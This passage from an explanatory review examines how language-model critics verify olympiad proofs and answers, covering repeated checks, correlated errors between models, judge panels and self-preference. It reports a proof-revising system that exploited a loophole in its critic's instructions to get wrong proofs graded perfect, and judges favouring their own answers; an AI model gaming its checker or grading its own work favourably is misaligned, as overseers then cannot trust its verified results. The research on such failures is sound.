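The paper names no outside graders for any of these tests. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini is the weakest evidence, because only DeepSeek's model had been trained to score well with the critic that did the grading.

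For the contest problems, the system revised its proofs until one passed all 64 checks or it had gone through 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues report that proofs of fully solved problems passed every check, and that on the other problems the model usually identified the real faults in its own proofs.

### The arithmetic of repeated checks

Both the labelling rule and the 64 checks depend on repetition. Suppose each pass of a critic catches a flaw with probability *d* and wrongly rejects a valid proof with probability *r*. If the passes are independent and a proof must survive all *k* of them, then

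false acceptance rate = (1 − *d*)^*k*

false rejection rate = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*

With *d* = 0.4, a single pass misses 60% of flawed proofs, but eight passes miss 0.6⁸, or 1.7%. With *r* = 0.03, one pass rejects 3% of valid proofs and eight passes reject 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22%. If half the proofs are valid, the share of accepted proofs that are valid (the precision) rises from 62% with one pass to 98% with eight.

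A majority vote would make this critic worse. Each pass is more likely to miss a flaw than to catch it, so the majority usually misses it too. With nine passes, the majority catches the flaw only 27% of the time, less often than a single pass does. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared majority voting on olympiad proofs with rejecting a proof if any pass found a flaw. Majority voting made almost no difference, while the stricter rule worked better the more passes they ran.

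The calculation changes if the critic always misses some flaws. Suppose a fifth of the flawed proofs contain such a flaw, and each pass catches the flaw in the others half the time. A single pass still catches 40% of flawed proofs on average. But the false acceptance rate after *k* passes is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5^*k*, which never falls below 20%. The table compares the two cases, assuming that half the proofs are valid and that passes reject valid proofs independently of one another.

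| Passes required | Valid proofs rejected | Flawed proofs accepted, independent passes | Precision | Flawed proofs accepted, a fifth invisible | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 60% | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| 8 | 22% | 1.7% | 98% | 20.3% | 79% |
| 16 | 39% | 0.03% | over 99% | 20.0% | 75% |
| 64 | 86% | almost 0% | almost 100% | 20.0% | 42% |

When some proofs have flaws the critic cannot detect, too many passes make acceptance less reliable, because the extra passes keep rejecting valid proofs but never reject the proofs with those flaws. After 64 passes, most of the accepted proofs are wrong.

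For any given average detection rate, independent passes catch the most flaws when every flaw is equally likely to be caught. The chance that *k* passes all miss a flaw is (1 − *x*)^*k*, where *x* is the chance that one pass catches it. This function is convex, so its average over flaws of different difficulty is at least as large as its value at the average *x* (Jensen's inequality). For the same reason, repeated passes reject fewer valid proofs when the same average rejection rate is spread unevenly among them. If every pass rejected the same 3% of valid proofs, eight passes would still reject only 3%.

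### Repeated checks in practice

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, tested rules of this kind on a system that NVIDIA modeled on DeepSeekMath-V2. Two versions of a model each judged a proof eight times, and the system accepted the proof only if all 16 judgments gave it full marks. The researchers tested this rule and two looser ones on 300 proofs, mostly chosen from those the system had not accepted.

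| Full marks required | Flawed proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

Three models from other companies supplied the ground truth, so these rates measure agreement with those models. The set also contains more difficult proofs than usual.

The judgments weren't independent. The strictest rule rejected 81.3% of valid proofs, which would mean, if the judgments were independent, that each had about a 10% chance of rejecting a valid proof. Allowing two dissenting judgments would then cut false rejections to about 21%, but the measured rate was 59.4%. Some valid proofs must have drawn objections much more often than others.

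A false rejection rate of 81.3% is high but acceptable in a system that can keep writing proofs, because a wrongly rejected proof stays in the pool for revision and can still become the final submission. Wrongly accepting a proof is worse because it ends the search.

The strictest rule accepted 25 proofs, and the jury gave full marks to 23 of them. One of the remaining two had a minor fault. The other relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and an explicit counterexample refutes its conclusion. This proof had received full marks in all 16 judgments and in eight more by a third version of the model.

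The system also entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, where official graders gave it 30 of 42 points, one above the gold medal threshold. The system's critic and the outside model jury had both scored it at about 32. The whole difference came from two proofs that the official graders gave one point each.

Invisible flaws become more common when the solver revises its proof in response to the critic, because the flaws that survive are the ones the critic doesn't notice. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system that revised proofs in this way. On 28 of 30 olympiad-style problems, the system produced a proof that its own critic graded as perfect five times in a row. A separate grader with a reference solution judged most of these proofs completely wrong. The paper attributes the failure to a logical loophole in the critic's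 instructions, which were the same every time it graded a proof.

A critic can also misapply a marking scheme in the same way each time. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a proof that set up a graph incorrectly and then applied a valid theorem to it. The critic added up credit for the separate parts of the marking scheme, even though the first error made the later argument meaningless. Its repeated grades were too close together for voting to have corrected them.

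Varying the checks may help more than repeating them. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, found two common ways critics missed errors. Sometimes the critic repeated the flawed reasoning and approved it, and sometimes it supplied a missing argument itself without reporting the gap. One of their prompts makes use of the second failure by asking the critic to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair is more than trivial.

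Across 12 prompts, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, identified the annotated error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs. The strictest prompt alone found 108. This result is optimistic, because an automated search had chosen the prompts using the same 140 proofs, and another model had written most of the error descriptions, which no human checked. Some prompts were also too strict to use alone, rejecting up to 37.3% of correct proofs. The final method called the model 12 times and accepted a proof if the model approved it at least eight times. On one test set, this raised the balanced accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B, from 75.5% to 85.2%.

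Huang and colleagues had the critic check the whole proof, then concentrate on each half, then on each quarter, stopping at the first error. On 1,000 olympiad proofs, GPT-5-mini caught about 66% of the flawed proofs in a single pass and about 82% with this method, but the share of valid proofs it accepted fell from 91.7% to 85.0%.

Some of those rejections may have been right. The researchers reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected but that were officially labeled "correct". They judged that nine contained a serious error the original graders had missed, nine had a minor fault, and the objections to the other two were unfounded. For Qwen3-30B, a smaller model, they judged 18 of 20 objections unfounded. The researchers were testing their own method, so independent experts might have counted fewer serious errors.

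### Right verdicts and wrong reasons

Shao and colleagues used another model to assess their critic's reasons. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared critics' reasons with those of human experts. One part of the benchmark, VerifierBench, contains 888 model-written proofs, mostly at the level of university courses and doctoral qualifying exams. Mathematicians explained what was wrong with each flawed proof and marked its first fatal error and any minor errors before it.

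One proof in the set is meant to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all curves enclosing a given area. It shows that a shortest curve, if there is one, must be a circle, but not that a shortest curve exists. The same kind of reasoning would "prove" that 1 is the largest whole number. If *N* is the largest, *N*² can't be larger than *N*, so *N* must be 1. Even if every line of the calculation in the circle proof is correct, the conclusion doesn't follow.

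Kong and colleagues scored each critic twice, once on its verdict alone and once on its verdict and reasons. The table shows the percentage of valid proofs accepted, the percentage of flawed proofs rejected, the credit for flawed proofs when reasons count, and F1 under both scoring methods. F1 is again the harmonic mean of the results on valid and flawed proofs.

| Critic | Valid accepted | Flawed rejected | F1, verdict only | Credit on flawed, with reasons | F1, with reasons |
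|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 55.8 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 55.1 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 39.1 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 54.4 | 35.0 | 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 55.0 | 32.0 | 47.9 |

Several models accept most proofs, including flawed ones. For example, gpt-oss-120b accepts over 95% of valid proofs but also more than 60% of flawed ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores highest, at 65.1, when reasons are included, although GPT-5.5 is ahead on verdicts alone.

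Even under the stricter score, a critic that rejects a flawed proof without finding its main error gets half credit, and one that finds the fatal error but misses minor ones can get three quarters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 55.8 is therefore its average credit, not the percentage of flawed proofs it rejected for the right reason. Dividing 55.8 by 70.6 gives an average credit of 0.79 for each flawed proof it rejected. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.92, perhaps because it objected only when the error was clear.

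The weakest critic in the table, gpt-oss-120b, graded the reasons. It could do this because it only needed to compare the critique with the experts' notes, and its grades agreed with human ones 96.7% of the time. DeepSeek's meta-verifier has a harder task because it must determine whether an alleged error is real without such notes.

The proofs are harder to judge than ordinary ones because Kong and colleagues removed proofs that repeated checks showed were easy to judge. They also counted a proof as flawed if it contained even a minor error. GPT-5.5 was too strict even by this standard. In 94 of its 95 false rejections, it penalised things like leaving out a routine step. Two thirds of the flawed proofs it accepted contained reasoning errors, most often unjustified leaps.

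Across 11 models and 31 problems used to test both proof writing and proof checking, models that wrote better proofs also rejected more flawed proofs (rank correlation 0.78). But they tended to accept fewer valid proofs (−0.49), so writing ability was only weakly related to the overall checking score (0.21).

Kong and colleagues also trained a critic, starting from the 35-billion-parameter model Intern-S2-Preview. They used about 2,000 expert annotations and about 1,200 extra proofs that models had repaired and stronger models had approved. The critic rejected 67.3% of flawed proofs in a held-out set when its reward depended only on its verdict, and 72.1% when the reward also depended on its reasons. The set has only 94 proofs, so the difference is fewer than five proofs. The final version, with all the training data and eight passes, reached an F1 of 82.1.

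This 82.1 can't be compared with the 65.1 above because it covers only verdicts, on 94 proofs instead of 888, and the trained critic could consult a reference solution. GPT-5.5 scored 70.6 on the same 94 proofs by the same measure, but Kong and colleagues gave the reference solution only to their trained critic, which may explain part of its lead. The result therefore doesn't show how well a critic performs without a reference solution.

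Repeating the trained critic's check changed the results much less than independent checks would have. In one pass, the critic rejected 77.0% of flawed proofs and accepted 81.4% of valid ones. If a proof is rejected whenever any pass rejects it, eight independent passes would have rejected almost every flawed proof and accepted only 19% of the valid ones. The actual eight passes rejected 85.0% and accepted 79.4%. The critic mostly gave the same verdict each time, so about two thirds of the flawed proofs it accepted after one pass were still accepted after eight.

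### Splitting a proof into parts

A critic may overlook an error in a long proof because a step and the result it depends on are pages apart. Barkallah and colleagues address this with a method called Pseudo-Formalization, which they tested on the Hard2Verify problems. A language model rewrites the proof as modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary mathematical language. For each module, the rewrite also lists the other modules whose conclusions it uses. No module may depend on itself through a chain of others, because that would make the proof circular.

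A critic then checks each module separately. It assumes the results the module cites are true, but it must check that their conditions hold. Another call to the model, the calibrator, decides which of the reported errors matter and where they are in the original proof. The whole process can run several times, and finding an error in any run is enough to reject the proof.

A flawed solution to a 2024 olympiad problem shows how this helps. The solution proves early on that a set can't contain both *d* and −*d*. A later lemma treats this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, but the set {1, −2} meets the first condition and not the second. The critic was given the exact statement of the earlier result when it checked the lemma, and it identified the difference.

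Barkallah and colleagues prove that if all the modules are short and inherit their assumptions through only a few levels, the text needed for one check stays below a fixed length, however many modules there are. Language models tend to do worse on longer inputs, so this limit should help, but the theorem covers only length, not accuracy. The rewrite may also change the proof, for example by repairing a gap, so the team had the model compare the rewrite with the original and correct any differences.

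Checking the reported errors was essential. When the calibrator had to accept every reported error on Hard2Verify as real, the method did worse than a critic that read the whole proof. Judging the steps separately was not enough on its own. When the critic judged each original step in its own call, with the whole solution in view but no rewrite, it needed about 56 calls per solution to find as many errors as the ordinary critic found in one. The full method raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof than the ordinary critic after eight runs.

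The team tested the method on research mathematics using 100 papers from arXiv, a public archive. Each paper's authors had later announced a correction, and the papers contained 109 known errors in total. In one paper, a reader had found a mistake in the calculations for Lemma 4.1, but the main results still held after the correction. GPT-5.4 mini read the uncorrected papers and listed the places where it found errors. Pseudo-Formalization found more of the known errors than the ordinary critic and raised fewer objections that didn't match a known error, but after eight runs both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors.

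This test checked only the location of an error, so a critic that objected to Lemma 4.1 for an invented reason would get full credit. Meta-verification is meant to remove this weakness. On the other hand, some objections counted as false alarms may have identified real errors that the authors had not found or mentioned, so true precision could be higher than measured.

In a smaller test, Barkallah and colleagues did compare the critic's reasons with those of referees. They took 16 proofs from First Proof, the project on unpublished research problems, and listed 24 errors from the referees' reports. GPT-5.5 acted as the critic and also judged whether each objection matched one of the referees'. In a single run, Pseudo-Formalization found 66% of the errors and the ordinary critic found 54%. About three quarters of each method's objections were right. Further runs raised Pseudo-Formalization's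 share of errors found to 71% but hardly changed the ordinary critic's. Only three of the 16 proofs were correct, too few to measure how often either method rejects a valid proof.

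## Agreement between models and the errors they share

Running the same critic on a proof many times doesn't help if the critic never notices the flaw. Another model might notice it, or might solve the problem without making that mistake. People without an answer key therefore often treat agreement between several attempts at a problem as evidence that the shared answer is right.

Self-consistency has one model solve a problem many times and takes the most common answer. Cross-model agreement compares the answers of several models that each solve the problem without seeing one another's work. The critics on a panel all read the same answer and vote on whether it is correct, so a persuasive but false passage can mislead all of them. They can also only vote yes or no, so any two critics that are wrong about an answer agree with each other.

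### Sampling one model many times

Self-consistency can't remove a mistake that the model makes nearly every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how common such mistakes are, using runs by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. In each run, a participant asked an OpenAI model the same question 50 times. Some of the questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. In 77% of the runs on these questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and in 48% of those highly consistent runs, that answer was wrong.

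Part of the consistency came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of the questions.

GPT-4.1 is a 2025 model, and in these runs it was not told to reason step by step. Adding that instruction for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini cut the share of its highly consistent answers that were wrong from 39% to 28%. In a smaller test of newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 was highly consistent on 88% of questions and wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent but more accurate, and 20% of its highly consistent answers were wrong. A few of the official answers may also be wrong, which would inflate all these error rates.

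### Asking different models to solve the problem

If models make different mistakes, their wrong answers will tend to differ while their correct answers match. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) tested this on seven benchmarks. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem. Three other models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) then each solved the problem once without seeing the candidates. For each candidate, the system counted how many of these three models gave the same answer, and it chose the candidate with the highest count. It broke ties in favor of the answer that was more common among the 12 candidates.

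Liu compared this method with self-consistency, with having Qwen3-235B score its own solutions from 0 to 10, and with four trained reward models. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each method chose a correct answer. AceMath-72B was the best of the reward models on the mathematics sets. The last row gives the percentage of problems for which at least one of the 12 candidates was correct, which is the highest score possible.

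| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen scores its own solutions | 95.9 | 93.2 | 62.2 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 26.3 | 43.9 |
| Self-consistency | 96.7 | 95.2 | 65.4 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| AceMath-72B reward model | – | 95.6 | – | 56.7 | 36.7 | 30.3 | – |
| Cross-model agreement | 97.2 | 96.6 | 72.6 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 35.9 | 46.2 |
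| Any candidate correct | 97.9 | 98.6 | 79.1 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 53.0 | 48.9 |

AIME is a competition mathematics exam with 30 problems in each year's set. On AIME 2024, the candidate answers included a correct one for 17 problems. Cross-model agreement picked a correct answer on all 17, self-consistency on 11, and self-scoring on 9. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the candidates instead, cross-model agreement again beat self-consistency by 20 percentage points on AIME 2024, but the two methods tied on AIME 2025.

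The panel's advantage may come from better solvers as well as from independence. On AIME 2024, the majority answer of all four models was right on 70% of problems, nearly twice Qwen's score with self-consistency. To separate the two effects, Liu compared panels of different models with repeated samples from each of the same models, with average accuracy held equal. The mixed panels scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the difference was between −0.8 and 3.6 points, so independence helped very little there.

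### The chance that every model gives the same wrong answer

Cross-model agreement fails completely when every model gives the same wrong answer, because nothing in the answers then signals a problem. Liu derives how often this should happen from three quantities:

- *a*, the models' mean accuracy
- *ρ*, the correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same problems
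- *s*, the shared-mistake rate, which is the probability that a model that gets a problem wrong gives the most popular wrong answer

The derivation assumes that every model has the same probability *p* of solving a given problem, that *p* varies between problems, and that the models succeed or fail independently on each problem. Their errors are still correlated across problems, because some problems are hard for all of them.

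Liu gives *p* a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters *ak* and (1 − *a*)*k*. Its mean is *a* and its variance is *a*(1 − *a*)/(*k* + 1). The correlation between two models' errors equals this variance divided by *a*(1 − *a*), so *ρ* = 1/(*k* + 1), which gives

*k* = 1/*ρ* − 1

The chance that all *M* models are wrong is the average of (1 − *p*)^*M* over all problems. For a beta distribution, this average is a product of *M* fractions. Each model that is wrong must also give the popular wrong answer, which adds a factor of *s* per model:

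P(all *M* give the same wrong answer) = *s*^*M* × [(1 − *a*)*k* / *k*] × [((1 − *a*)*k* + 1) / (*k* + 1)] × … × [((1 − *a*)*k* + *M* − 1) / (*k* + *M* − 1)]

For three models with *a* = 0.7, *ρ* = 0.25 and *s* = 0.5, *k* = 3 and (1 − *a*)*k* = 0.9. The first model is wrong on 0.9/3 = 30% of problems. When it is wrong, the second is also wrong 1.9/4 = 47.5% of the time, and when both are wrong, the third is wrong 2.9/5 = 58% of the time. All three are therefore wrong on 8.3% of problems. Multiplying by 0.5³ gives a 1.0% chance that they all give the same wrong answer. If their errors were independent, that chance would be 0.3³ × 0.5³, or 0.3%.

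By the same method, the chance that all three models are right is 0.70 × 0.775 × 0.82 = 44.5%. A unanimous answer is therefore correct about 98% of the time in this example. The next table keeps three models and *ρ* = 0.25 but varies the accuracy and the shared-mistake rate. The shared-mistake rate is 1 for any question with only two possible answers, including whether a given answer is correct.

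| Mean accuracy | Shared-mistake rate | All right | All give the same wrong answer | Unanimous answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 44.5% | 1.0% | 98% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 44.5% | 8.3% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 8.3% | 5.6% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 8.3% | 44.5% | 16% |

Unanimous agreement among models is much weaker evidence that their answer is correct when the problem is one they usually get wrong, and people are most likely to lack an answer key for hard problems like these. Unanimity is also weaker evidence when the models have few wrong answers to choose from.

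All four models in Liu's panel gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of MATH-500 problems, none of the 60 AIME problems, 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test covering many subjects. A slip in a calculation can lead to almost any number, so wrong answers in mathematics seldom match. Wrong answers match more often on multiple-choice tests because the wrong options are limited, and often only one or two are plausible.

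The rate was not always low in mathematics, however. It was 4.0% on OlympiadBench, higher than on GPQA, but the panel was unanimous much more often on OlympiadBench (53% of problems) than on GPQA (13%). About 7% of its unanimous answers on OlympiadBench were wrong, compared with 23% on GPQA and 30% on MMLU-Pro.

Some mistakes that models share on science questions come from a common convention or assumption. One GPQA question asks how many revolutions a particle makes in a synchrocyclotron, a type of accelerator. All four models set up the calculation the same way and answered 2,500, but the official answer is 3,536. Liu examined all six of the panel's unanimous errors on GPQA and found that two were correct answers the grading program failed to recognise. The program may have missed other correct answers too, because the panel scored only 36.9% on GPQA, while Ding measured 63% for one of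 its members, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 48 of the questions.

The simplest form of the formula predicted a shared-error rate of 41% on MMLU-Pro, compared with the actual 14.3%, because it allows for only one popular wrong answer. A version that allows for several was off by an average of 0.9 percentage points across the seven benchmarks. But measuring *a*, *ρ* and *s* requires an answer key, so the formula can't show that a panel is reliable on a new kind of question that has no key.

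### Evidence that models share mistakes

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions, without internet access. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure could be read in two ways, but both show that the models share mistakes more often than chance would produce. If it compares pairs of models, choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. If it is the share of wrong answers that went to the most popular wrong option, two models choosing at random would average 67%.

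The majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, but identifying the best model requires an answer key. For someone who didn't know which model to trust, the vote would have been a sensible choice, because it beat 11 of the 15 models and was about ten points more accurate than the average one.

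They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and infer that the models collectively know the answers but that voting can't recover them. The figure doesn't support this inference, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75^15, or 98.7%, of questions.

Some of the shared errors had little to do with how the models reason. Two of the ten hardest questions were about a government resolution whose text the models didn't have, and adding more models would not have supplied it. Another question depended on a court ruling issued after the models were trained, and a fourth had a faulty option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

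Models also tend to make the same errors in larger studies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. For 349 models on a second set of questions, most with ten options, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance.

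Shared errors weaken a critic that judges answers by solving the problem again. In the earlier example, when the critic and the model it checked were both wrong, they gave the same answer 25% of the time, and the critic's acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by 16. If that share were 60%, the critic would accept 12% of wrong answers instead of 5%, and the factor would fall to 6.7. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated that of stronger ones.

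The more accurate two models were, the more often their mistakes matched, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They measured similarity by how often two models give the same answer, right or wrong, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

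The expected agreement is how often two models would agree if they had the same accuracies as the pair being compared and chose at random among the wrong options whenever they answered incorrectly. Goel and colleagues grouped models by accuracy and, within each group, compared only models from different developers. Similarity was highest in the most accurate group.

Faulty answer keys could produce some of this trend. If the official answer is wrong, two good models that both give the true answer are counted as sharing a mistake. As models improve, they make fewer real errors, so these false ones make up a growing share of the errors counted. Neither study's main result rules this out, and both used models that are now old. The Colombian results suggest the same trend in newer models, since the four most accurate ones chose similar answers despite coming from four different companies.

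Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Each judge tended to give higher marks to models similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

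### Panels of critics

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven companies judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people.

Kohli used a formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent votes the nine were worth. If *k* votes each have variance *σ*² and an average correlation of *φ*, the variance of their average is *σ*²[1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*]/*k*. For *n* independent votes it would be *σ*²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

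effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. At the same correlation, adding more models could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, about the same as its best member (71.8%) and better than its average member (67.5%). The nine models were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those. Kohli calculates that if the votes had been independent, only about 0.02% of the unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

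Some of these pairs contain ambiguous sentences, which makes human opinion an uncertain standard for them, but ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes. Kohli also tested the models on RewardBench, where a critic picks the better of two answers to a question. The panel was worth 1.99 votes there and was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for its best member.

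Critics can share errors even when they work in different ways. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, a model that outputs a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no reasons. In the cases where Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent.

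Some of this agreement may reflect a standard that differs from the human raters'. On most of the sets that used graded scales, Jev and the language models all gave lower marks than the human raters, who had different instructions. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) reports a similar gap for three models that diagnosed students' difficulties from mathematics tutoring conversations. Cohen's kappa was 0.76 to 0.78 for each pair of models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 for each model against the human labels. Judging the models only by their agreement with one another would have overestimated their accuracy.

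### A model as the critic of its own work

When a model judges its own answer, it is likely to repeat any mistake it made in writing the answer. If it has learned a false formula, it will use the formula in the solution and accept it in the critique. It may also rate its own answers higher for other reasons, such as their style, a tendency researchers call self-preference.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured self-preference in eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each question, without being told who wrote them. The researchers calculated

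self-preference = average rank from the other seven models − rank from the answer's own model

Self-preference can be measured by how many places higher a model ranks its own answer than the other models do on average. If a model ranks its answer second and the others rank it fourth on average, the result is 2. Because the measure compares rankings of the same answer, a model doesn't score higher just for writing good answers. All eight models tested favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. In simulated conversations with patients, the effect was about half as large.

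One explanation for self-preference is that models recognise their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) introduced this idea after finding that models trained to recognise their own summaries also came to prefer them more strongly. When Ansari and colleagues told the models who had written each answer, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.094 places. Knowing who wrote an answer therefore doesn't seem to cause the bias, though a model might still respond to familiar wording.

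Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies mistook poor judgment for self-preference, because a model that gets a question wrong is often a bad judge of any answer to it. They took cases in which a model's own answer was worse than a competitor's and measured how often the model still chose its own. They then replaced its answer with an equally poor one from another model and measured how often it chose that. They counted only the difference between the two rates as self-preference.

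On one set of general questions, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own worse answer 39.1% of the time, but only 6.8 points remained after the comparison. About half of the earlier findings that Roytburg and colleagues re-examined were no longer statistically significant. Some models still showed a real preference for their own answers. Among the larger Qwen2.5 models, this preference grew with size on the same questions, from 4.9 points at 7 billion parameters to 11.9 at 32 billion. The models they tested were mostly from 2024. Nobody has applied this control to the doctors' questions, so the 1.22 places may also include shared beliefs about medicine.

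The same issue affects Liu's finding that Qwen3-235B chose poorly among its own 12 solutions. Liu concludes that a model cannot judge its own candidates, but did not have another general model score the same solutions with the same instructions. Two of the trained reward models, which had not written the solutions, reached 33.3% on AIME 2024, barely above Qwen's 30.0%. Reading and scoring solutions may have been harder than solving the problems again, whichever model wrote them.

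If most of the problem is poor judgment on hard questions, having a different model of similar ability check the answer will fix only part of it. The second model won't be biased by having written the answer, but it may still be unable to tell that the answer is wrong.

These results bear on self-correction, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, a 2023 paper by Jie Huang and colleagues, is about models that revise with no outside information on whether they were right. GPT-4 had no such information when it attempted graph colouring, and its answers got worse when it acted on its own critiques. The paper's title no longer holds as a general rule, because reasoning models now find and fix many errors while they write. DeepSeekMath-V2 also improved its proofs by revising them, though its training had included rewards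 from a separate critic and rewards for honest self-assessment.

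## Estimating a critic's accuracy with few labels or none

Measuring a critic's false acceptance rate directly requires an answer key, as does measuring the inputs to the formula for a unanimous wrong answer. Without one, it isn't obvious how to tell whether a critic is good.

### Inferring error rates from agreement

This problem arose in medicine long before language models. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate the error rates of each of the fallible observers who compile patient records, even when the patient's true response is not available.

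A simple case shows why this is possible. Suppose three critics judge the same answers, and each has a single error rate that is the same for correct and wrong answers. Suppose also that their errors are independent. Two critics agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their error rates are *e*₁ and *e*₂,

2 × agreement − 1 = (1 − 2*e*₁)(1 − 2*e*₂)

The critics' error rates can be calculated without an answer key if, for example, critics 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, critics 1 and 3 on 66%, and critics 2 and 3 on 62%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (1 − 2*e*₁)² = 0.64, so critic 1's error rate, *e*₁, is 10%. The same steps give error rates of 20% for critic 2 and 30% for critic 3.

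The agreement rate between two critics gives only one equation for two unknown error rates. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) prove in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* that three critics are enough, and two generally are not, even when each critic has different error rates on correct and wrong answers. Even with three critics, error rates of 90%, 80% and 70% would produce the same agreement as 10%, 20% and 30%, so the estimate depends on assuming that the critics are better than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to language models, chooses the solution that agrees with the majority vote.

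Dawid and Skene's full method handles any number of raters and categories. It can start from a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and estimate each rater's error rates as if that guess were right. It then uses those rates to revise the probability of each label, giving reliable raters more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

The method assumes that, given the true label, raters make errors independently of one another. Language models violate this assumption badly. Kohli found that all nine models on the panel were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 sentence pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair.

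Shared errors make the critics seem more accurate than they are. Suppose all three critics misjudge the same 10% of answers, and on the rest each errs independently 10% of the time. Each critic's true error rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. Any two of them agree on 83.8% of answers, and from this the formula gives an estimated error rate of only 8.9%, because it treats most of the shared mistakes as correct verdicts. If the three critics made all their mistakes together, they would always agree and the estimate would be zero.

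Ameur and colleagues simulated this problem. As the dependence between three critics grew, the average error of the label-free estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points. An estimate that also used human labels on a random 10% of items stayed within about one point throughout.

### Counting contradictions

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked how much shared error anyone can prove without labels. In their setting, two models judge the same fixed claims. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' false acceptance rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors on false claims, the share of false claims that both accept is

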